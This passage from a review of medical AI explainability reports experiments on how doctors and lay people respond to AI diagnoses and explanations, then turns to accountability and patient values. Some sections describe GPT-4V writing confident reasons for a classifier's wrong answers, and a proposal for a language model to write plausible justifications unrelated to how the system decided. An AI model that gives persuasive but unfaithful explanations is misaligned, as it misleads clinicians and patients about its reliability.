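| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

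The written explanation made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. It still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would beat no explanation as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation treats all errors as equal, and a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles.

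The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong is also less certain than it appears in the table. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the estimated loss was 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

A separate network classified the photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for that network's answer. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. The instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious explanation might have misled fewer people.

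The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses without a list of options, mostly for four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right on about 79% of their photographs, raised this by about 21 percentage points. Doctors gained 25.8 points when they saw only its answer and 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. Zewe, in the MIT news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that explanations held them back.

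Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues think medical experience protected them. An additional experiment partly supports this, because 320 medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

Differences in starting accuracy weaken the evidence for a firewall. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose, while the lay people started at about 70%. The measure of deference also depends on accuracy. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they misjudged every photograph that the AI misjudged. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would misjudge two such photographs in 78% of cases, and would count as deferential. Lower skill would therefore make the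 students look more deferential even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI.

The figures also suggest that the doctors often rejected good advice, which an experiment measuring only over-reliance would not detect. Even with the AI, they put the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases, far below the AI's own accuracy.

### Whether to show the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the two judgements. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw it from the start, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Both groups ended up about equally accurate, but deferential participants tended to be more common among those who saw the AI first.

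The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Each of the eight conditions had about 19 of the 153 doctors, so this increase amounts to three or four people. Among lay people the average increase was 8.4 points and not statistically significant. This experiment is not strong evidence that people think more independently after committing to an answer, although that is plausible.

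### Doctors who accepted wrong answers

A team led from Johns Hopkins University found much less resistance to wrong advice. In its experiment, published in 2024, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They received correct advice on six and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. The AI was imaginary, and a panel of radiologists had previously chosen the cases and written its advice. Three radiologists on the team prepared the explanations.

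Some doctors saw local explanations, which were boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The rest saw global explanations, which placed the X-ray beside a typical example of the diagnosis the AI suggested. When the AI's advice was correct, 92.8% of the doctors' diagnoses were right with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, 23.6% were right with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

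Whether the advice was correct mattered far more than how it was explained. On the same set of X-rays, doctors made the right diagnosis about 89% of the time after correct advice and 25% of the time after wrong advice. One patient had dislocated the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 doctors who received correct advice with a box on the X-ray diagnosed this correctly, compared with three of the 23 who received wrong advice with a box.

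The website filled in the AI's diagnosis for participants, who could accept it, edit it or start again. This probably made it easier to agree with the AI than in the skin experiment, where doctors had to enter their own diagnoses. The researchers had also described the AI as comparable to experts.

The boxes saved doctors a few seconds per case, possibly because the doctors checked less. Whether the advice was right or wrong, boxes also increased what the researchers called simple trust, measured by how quickly a doctor's final answer came to match the advice. Every doctor received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

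### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The clearest result in favour of written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short history and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group worked alone, and three other groups received advice from the language model GPT-4 in different formats.

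The standard format was a short paragraph with a single diagnosis and little or no reasoning. The differential format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief comment on each. The chain-of-thought format gave one diagnosis and explained it step by step. Radiologists who received the chain-of-thought format were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard format. Radiologists who received the standard or differential format were not significantly more accurate than those working alone.

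GPT-4's own accuracy also depended on the format. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and in 15 in the standard format. When it listed five possible diagnoses, the first was right in 13. Some of the benefit of the step-by-step format may therefore have come from better advice instead of better explanations. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for that format, but it was no longer significant when they included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. They point out that this excludes the cases where advice made the most difference.

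They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this. Each range below covers cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

| Format | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81–90% | 25–31% |
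| Differential (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice just as often with the standard format, which contained little reasoning, as with step-by-step reasons. They rejected it far less often with a list of five diagnoses. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format. Still, the step-by-step format seems to have helped mainly by giving radiologists more good advice and making them more likely to accept it. As Spitzer and colleagues suggest, the list may have done harm by appearing to cover every possible diagnosis.

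### More detail, with mixed results

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first assessed ten images alone. They then assessed four more sets of ten, with more information from the AI each time: its classification, then its estimated probabilities as well, then also the tumour's location, and finally the location marked with high and low confidence.

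Clinicians were more accurate with any of the four versions of the AI than when working alone. Their accuracy was about 74% when the AI showed only its classification and hardly changed when it added probabilities. It fell by about 7 percentage points when the AI also showed the tumour's location, whether or not it marked its confidence. The clinicians took longest with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand than the simplest.

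All the clinicians went through the versions in the same order, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline. They also gave their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI, so the experiment did not record what those who felt neutral would have chosen. These results are a good reason to test a detailed display before installing it in a hospital, but they do not establish that detail makes doctors less accurate.

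A larger experiment on skin cancer found the opposite. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares 76 dermatologists' performance with plain AI advice and with explanations designed for their specialty. With the explanations, their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy cases that a doctor classifies correctly. But while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

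### Acceptance, confidence and accuracy

Some experiments measure whether doctors accept an AI's advice, but not whether they should. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before operations. They saw the AI's recommendation alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical language. Among senior doctors, the average weight of advice was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP values, and 0.73 when the clinical interpretation was added. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and ease of use rose too.

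This is good evidence that doctors find a clinical explanation more persuasive than SHAP values alone, but not that they ordered more suitable amounts of blood. If the recommendation were wrong, a doctor who moved 73% of the way towards it would usually do worse than one who moved 34%.

Doctors may like an explanation because it agrees with what they already think. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports strong support for SHAP charts in interviews with heart specialists and other professionals. One clinician was pleased that the top factor matched their first guess, while another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A chart that confirms a doctor's expectations may reassure them, but it won't help if the doctor and the model are making the same mistake.

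Confidence can also change without a matching change in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased confidence and trust compared with AI without explanations. In the fetal age experiment, average confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The clinicians were doing the task for the third time by then, which could also have made them more confident. In the chest X-ray experiment, the type of explanation affected accuracy after correct advice but did not noticeably affect confidence.

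Confidence is useful when it is higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, because the doctor then knows when to order another test. Xu and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.08 for doctors working alone, but 0.49 with written explanations. This may be the study's best evidence that such explanations help doctors, although they did not improve accuracy more than the AI's answer alone. For lay people, written explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

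It is uncertain whether doctors can tell when an explanation helps them. In the fetal age experiment, those who said the explanations helped them tended to improve. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on prescribing, in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match its influence on their decisions. Their experiment included only ten clinicians, so the finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

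### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is expertise in the particular task. A radiologist can look for the enlarged lymph nodes that a written explanation mentions, whereas a primary care doctor who rarely sees a certain skin disease may know too little to judge the AI's reasons for diagnosing it. The sonographers were experienced, but they normally measure the fetal head and compare the result with a growth chart. Nobody had trained them to judge age by eye, and several found the model's comparisons confusing.

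The radiology and dermatology results suggest that explanations help most when they make claims the reader already knows how to check. That would also explain why many sonographers gained little from a true account of a network's comparisons. However, this interpretation was made after the fact, and none of these experiments was designed to test it.

The format of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students found one explanation method more trustworthy and easier to understand than SHAP. When the researchers separated content from format, the only clear difference was between a written version of that method and a chart of SHAP values. Participants seem to have preferred text to charts. An experiment that compares a written explanation with a heat map therefore cannot easily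 show which has the better reasons.

Many of these explanations also present only one side. The similar photographs in the skin experiment all showed the diagnosis the AI had chosen, and the text GPT-4V wrote supported that diagnosis. A lay person who saw three photographs of melanoma beside a harmless mole had no photographs of harmless moles to compare it with. As one would expect, such explanations increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

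The evidence on when to show doctors an AI's diagnosis is mixed. Xu and colleagues favour asking doctors for their own diagnosis first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on earlier diagnostic software, which found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Both findings could be correct, because a doctor who has already decided is less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. The better order therefore depends partly on how often the AI is right and how good the doctor is alone.

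Small samples make all these differences harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues had only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, so a few unusually good ones could noticeably change a group's average. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step reasons over the standard format was no longer statistically significant. The larger experiments also included few cases of wrong advice. Each doctor in the chest X-ray experiment saw only two, and the researchers warn that they may have missed an effect of the explanations on those cases.

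None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one that looked the same. The chest X-ray experiment had no real model for an explanation to match, and GPT-4V had no access to the skin classifier's inner workings. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of how doctors respond to different displays than of whether fidelity helps them.

### What a screen of test cases leaves out

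Doctors in a clinic can press on a rash, ask about a recent tick bite or order tests, any of which may help them catch a wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues showed them only a photograph, without even the patient's age, which may be one reason the doctors' accuracy without AI was so low. The experiment could therefore exaggerate how much doctors need AI.

Clinicians can also face pressures in practice that are missing from experiments. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A radiologist with a long list of scans may skip a 190-word explanation that a volunteer would read carefully. The Johns Hopkins team acknowledged that its website could not reproduce time pressure or concern for real patients.

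In some of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than a hospital would want from a system in regular use. It gave wrong advice on a quarter of the chest X-rays and a sixth of the moles. If a hospital's system is wrong once in 50 cases, a doctor may see dozens of correct answers in a row and gradually stop checking. Or the doctor may learn over several months which kinds of scan the system misreads. A single online session cannot show which happens, or whether explanations make one more likely.

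The proportion of sick patients was also unrealistic. Half of the moles in the lay experiment were melanomas, whereas most moles that worry people are harmless. A realistic mixture would give a different average change in accuracy, because the AI affected people's judgements of melanomas and harmless moles differently.

None of these experiments followed patients. The benefit of an explanation that prevents a wrong diagnosis depends on whether the mistake would have delayed cancer treatment or led to a patient using a cream they didn't need. To measure this benefit, a hospital would have to assign explanations at random during ordinary care and record what happened to its patients.

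## What clinicians and patients need to know before relying on a system

Several of the experiments found that explanations can raise clinicians' confidence without making them more accurate, so a doctor who feels sure of a system may have little reason to be. Suppose two doctors use software that gives a patient a 30% risk of kidney failure over the next two days. One feels confident because a chart of SHAP values matches her first guess. The other is uneasy, but has read a study from his own hospital in which about 30 of every 100 patients with that score developed kidney failure. The uneasy doctor has much better grounds for using the figure.

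Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify a doctor's reliance on a system in everyday practice. On their view, a doctor may follow the most accurate tool available, even if the theory behind it later turns out to be wrong. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, disagree because they think trust between doctors and patients also requires faithful explanations suited to each. But they too distinguish trust from good grounds for it, and warn that a plausible explanation with low fidelity can produce misplaced confidence.

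A doctor also has to know what an accuracy figure refers to. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The review found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as using the same international definition, but most left out its criterion for urine output, which Pierce and colleagues call the definition's best guide to how patients will fare.

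Small differences in how developers program the definition can also change the result. Suppose the rule is that a patient has the injury if she passes less than 6 ml of urine per kilogram of body weight over 12 hours. A patient who weighs 80 kg passes 30 ml an hour for eleven hours and 60 ml in the other hour, which makes 390 ml. The limit for her weight is 480 ml, so she has the injury. A program that required low output in every hour would miss it, because 60 ml is above the hourly limit of 40 ml. So would a program that used her ideal weight of 60 kg, which lowers the 12-hour limit to 360 ml. To sort this out, the doctor needs the developer to publish the exact definition, but doesn't need an explanation of the model.

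Pierce and colleagues accept that accuracy across a group cannot reveal a mistake about one unusual patient. For example, kidney predictions often use creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. A patient who has lost a leg produces less of it, so her blood test may look reassuring even though her kidneys are failing. A doctor who knows that the program relies on creatinine can allow for this, so a list of the program's inputs might be enough.

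### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues think the best reason to seek explanations is to improve care for future patients. The current patient needs the decision most likely to help, but future patients will benefit if researchers find out why a disease takes the course it does.

In sepsis, a factor that predicts death may not be a good target for treatment. Patients with sepsis who develop kidney injury are more likely to die, and a program could use this to predict deaths accurately. But sepsis also kills in other ways, so a drug that completely prevented the kidney injury might save few of these patients. To estimate how many it would save, researchers have to work out how many of the deaths the kidney injury causes.

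SHAP and similar methods do not explain the disease. A large SHAP value for kidney injury shows that the model used kidney injury to predict death, and at most suggests a hypothesis for researchers to test. In their 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen add that researchers can also look for new relationships by studying a black box's inputs and outputs. They consider scientific discovery a side issue because these systems are mainly meant to help with care.

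Pierce and colleagues reply, in effect, that the two are connected. A model that relied on the type of X-ray machine to recognise a lung disease could be accurate in one hospital and fail in another. Researchers who understood the disease would know that the type of machine has nothing to do with the disease.

A good causal theory is not enough to justify a treatment. Doctors used to give dopamine to protect the kidneys because it makes patients pass more urine. According to Pierce and colleagues, randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. Pierce and colleagues therefore want trials for any treatment, however well researchers understand its mechanism. They accept accurate but unexplained systems only as long as research into causes continues. This condition may be hard to enforce, since a hospital whose software works well has little reason to pay for that research.

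### How hospital staff come to trust a result

Doctors rely every day on colleagues whose reasoning they cannot follow in detail. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes how this works, using observational studies of staff in breast cancer screening and treatment. The fieldwork dates from when clinics still used film, but the working relationships are still common.

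In the UK screening programme, two radiologists examined each mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They compared two views of the breast, used a magnifying glass and measured features with their fingers. Each wrote a short comment on a form. In one example, the first radiologist wrote "new" and the second suggested that the feature was related to hormone replacement therapy. A patient would learn little from such notes, but another radiologist, who knew what to look for, could understand them and disagree. The form also preserved the reasons in case anyone later questioned the decision.

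At treatment meetings, the clinician responsible for a patient summarised her history, a radiologist showed the images and a pathologist reported on the biopsy. They agreed on the next step, which the clinician recorded. Nurses could add details about the patient's life, and surprising results led to debate. A surgeon could rely on the pathologist's report without being able to repeat the analysis, because the pathologist had a recognised role and was there to answer questions. Procter and colleagues call this *organisational accountability*, meaning that staff must show one another and the organisation that they have acted properly.

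The researchers also watched radiologists use a computer tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms but gave no reasons. Whenever radiologists disagreed with a mark, they had to work out why it was there. One dismissed a row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another had learned that the tool often marked flaws "along the edge of the film". Procter and colleagues call this accumulated experience the system's *biography*. It was likely to be incomplete and inaccurate because each radiologist relied only on their own memory.

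The tool never came into regular use, and Procter and colleagues blame this partly on its failure to explain its results. But it also produced many false alarms, so we can't tell whether explanations would have led clinicians to use it. Procter and colleagues argue that even an accurate tool would need to provide some explanation of its results, because its accuracy could vary between types of tumour or decline over time, and because radiologists would still need information to explain their own decisions.

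One proposal is to turn the biography into a shared, searchable record of what the system concluded in past cases, what clinicians did about it and what the patient turned out to have. A radiologist who saw a mark at the edge of an image could look up how often such marks had been cancer. A lack of similar cases would be a reason for caution. The hospital could also use the record to notice if the system was getting worse.

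This is a good proposal, and most of it would work with a black box because it depends on performance records. One practical difficulty is that a clinic may take years to learn that it missed a cancer, although it soon finds out whether a woman it recalled has one. Procter and colleagues also expect that checking AI systems could use up some of the promised savings.

Clinicians can't question an AI tool about its conclusion in a treatment meeting. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* makes a similar point about opaque human decisions, which other people can at least probe in conversation. A hospital has to decide who will present the tool's results, who will check them and who can decide to stop using the tool. If no one has these roles, a result has less support than a colleague's opinion, even if it is more accurate.

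### Explanation, performance data or a responsible person

*Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* divides the demand for explicable AI into the questions of how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Many arguments for explainability treat these as one question. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments count strongly against black boxes that act without a clinician, but not against those that only advise one.

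Some publications hold that patients cannot give informed consent to treatment unless someone explains the algorithm behind it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients need to know the benefits and risks, not the mechanism. They point out that patients consent to treatment for idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and for conditions that doctors diagnose by ruling out everything else. They also cite estimates that as many as two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors never give a biomedical cause.

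The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the conditions she ruled out, and the patient can ask about one she missed. But a patient would still learn more from performance data than from an explanation of the model. The patient needs to know how often the diagnosis is wrong, how often the treatment helps and what the alternatives are, and she needs a doctor to discuss them with. According to one publication in the review, an explanation can also help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis, but a doctor could often do the same by showing her the scan.

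A second argument is that explanations help clinicians detect errors. The experiments give this mixed support at best, and Blackman and Veerapen note that explanations can also be wrong, which adds another source of error. They suggest that clinicians instead check whether the patient resembles the people in the training data. This check would not catch every problem. In one example from the review, a model for diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. The remedy was to test the model in that hospital. An explanation is more useful for catching a mistake about one patient, for instance if it shows that the system used last week's blood test.

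Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can never improve performance and may reduce it. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best model in a subset cannot be better than the best in the whole set. This is true, but a hospital has to choose from the few models that exist. Developers may also build a better model if they can read it and correct errors in its data, as Rudin argues.

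Blackman and Veerapen say that explainable models have the same problem with bias as black boxes, since both learn from flawed records. An explanation of one patient's result will rarely reveal unfair treatment of a group. Separate accuracy figures for each group are better evidence, but only if they measure the right outcome. A model that uses medical costs as a measure of illness might predict costs equally well for two groups, yet underestimate illness in the group that has more trouble getting treatment. A hospital would discover this only if someone asked why the developer had chosen costs, and that person would need the authority to act on the answer.

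The argument about responsibility is that doctors cannot answer for advice if they cannot examine its basis. Some authors reply that doctors use MRI scanners without understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics, and they compare black boxes to clinical guidelines instead. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines are based only on expert opinion, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know. But guidelines usually include reasons and their authors' names, so a doctor can find out what the experts thought.

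*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives an example that tests all these replies. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary AI system, which performs about as well as clinicians do, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient's doctor, Parker, would rather give no treatment and watch closely. Evidence on such small clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

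Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that Parker should defer to the system, overrule it or ask another doctor to decide. The right response depends on why Parker and the system disagree. The system may have found a pattern in similar patients that Parker overlooked, while Parker has heard the patient describe a bad experience with blood thinners. Both could also be wrong.

Pozzi and colleagues also note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. This seriously limits the view that accuracy alone justifies a doctor in relying on a system. Testing can show how many patients bled or developed another clot on each treatment, but it cannot determine how much bleeding is worth risking to prevent a clot. Parker needs the test figures and must also be able to tell the patient why one risk seemed more important than the other.

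### Which outcome the system favours

Even a diagnostic system depends on value choices that no accuracy test can settle. If a screening service considers missing a cancer 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, it should recall anyone whose risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%.

These choices matter even more in treatment recommendations. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and ranked them by expected survival time. Patients could bring in their own priorities only afterwards. McDougall warns that fixed and hidden values in such systems could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide what is best for patients. The usual ideal today is *shared decision making*, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge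 and the patient's values help determine the treatment.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, a patient with advanced cancer who wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor's algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that multiplies time alive by a score for its quality. The algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims to keep her comfortable. The figures below are invented, but show how the choice of goal can change the recommendation.

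| Option | Average survival | Quality score | Quality-adjusted survival | Chance of living six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 4 months | 0.70 | 2.8 months | 20% |
| Standard chemotherapy | 7 months | 0.35 | 2.5 months | 65% |
| Intensive chemotherapy | 9 months | 0.25 | 2.3 months | 45% |

A system that maximised average survival would recommend intensive chemotherapy, which helps some patients live much longer but kills others early. A system that maximised quality-adjusted survival would recommend palliative care. Alice has the best chance of seeing her granddaughter with standard chemotherapy, which neither system would rank first. Another patient in the paper, Hal, has settled his affairs and has no such event to wait for. He might well choose palliative care, which a system that put survival above quality of life would rank last.

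Both systems could use the same perfectly accurate forecasts, so validation would not reveal the problem. SHAP values might show Alice that her age and the spread of her tumour mattered most, but not that the system had not taken her goal into account. Her doctor could tell her this, but only if the developer had disclosed what the system maximises.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that even this disclosure is not enough. The algorithm might have rejected chemotherapy because it expected severe side effects, or because it expected Alice to die before the birth even with treatment. She might accept moderate discomfort for a good chance of being there, but not severe discomfort for a poor one. If the system showed a separate forecast for each option, as in the table, she and her doctor could discuss that choice. Researchers could also test each forecast separately. In *Investigating Context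 in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, clinicians similarly wanted information they could act on, while AI experts tended to focus on performance measures.

McDougall wants systems to adapt to each patient's values. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that they can do this fully, because a questionnaire covering everything a patient might care about would be too long. Priorities can also change suddenly, for instance if a patient who had decided against further treatment learns that her daughter is pregnant.

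They suggest adding a language model that writes possible justifications for the recommendation, without claiming to describe how the system reached it. It might write that chemotherapy would give Alice only six more months and make her moderately unwell. The doctor would check the medical facts, and Alice could answer that six months was exactly what she wanted. They think a faithful explanation could be less helpful. In their example, Hal learns that the algorithm recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton. He might reject the advice as absurd, even though palliative care suits him for other reasons.

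The badminton example shows that a recommendation can be right for a patient even if the system reached it in an odd way. Hal's doctor would still want to know about the badminton, since it is a reason to doubt the system's forecasts for other patients. Alice could also be harmed if the language model guessed wrongly. Suppose the algorithm had detected signs that chemotherapy would not work for her, but the language model wrote that it would give her six months. If her doctor had no reason to doubt this, she might go through the treatment for nothing. A justification is safe to use only if its facts come from tested forecasts.

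Mishra argues in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* that shared decisions do not require any explanation of the model. Alice's case largely supports this, because she needs to know the likely results of each option and which one the system favours. The doctor can supply the rest by asking what she wants.

The ranking may still influence that conversation. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?* warns that decision support can nudge clinicians towards what is best for a population, which may not suit the individual. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* recommends an order of discussion that might help. The doctor first makes sure the patient understands her illness, then asks about her values and goals, and only then goes through the options and helps her choose. A doctor who followed this order would hear about Alice's granddaughter before looking at the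 ranking.
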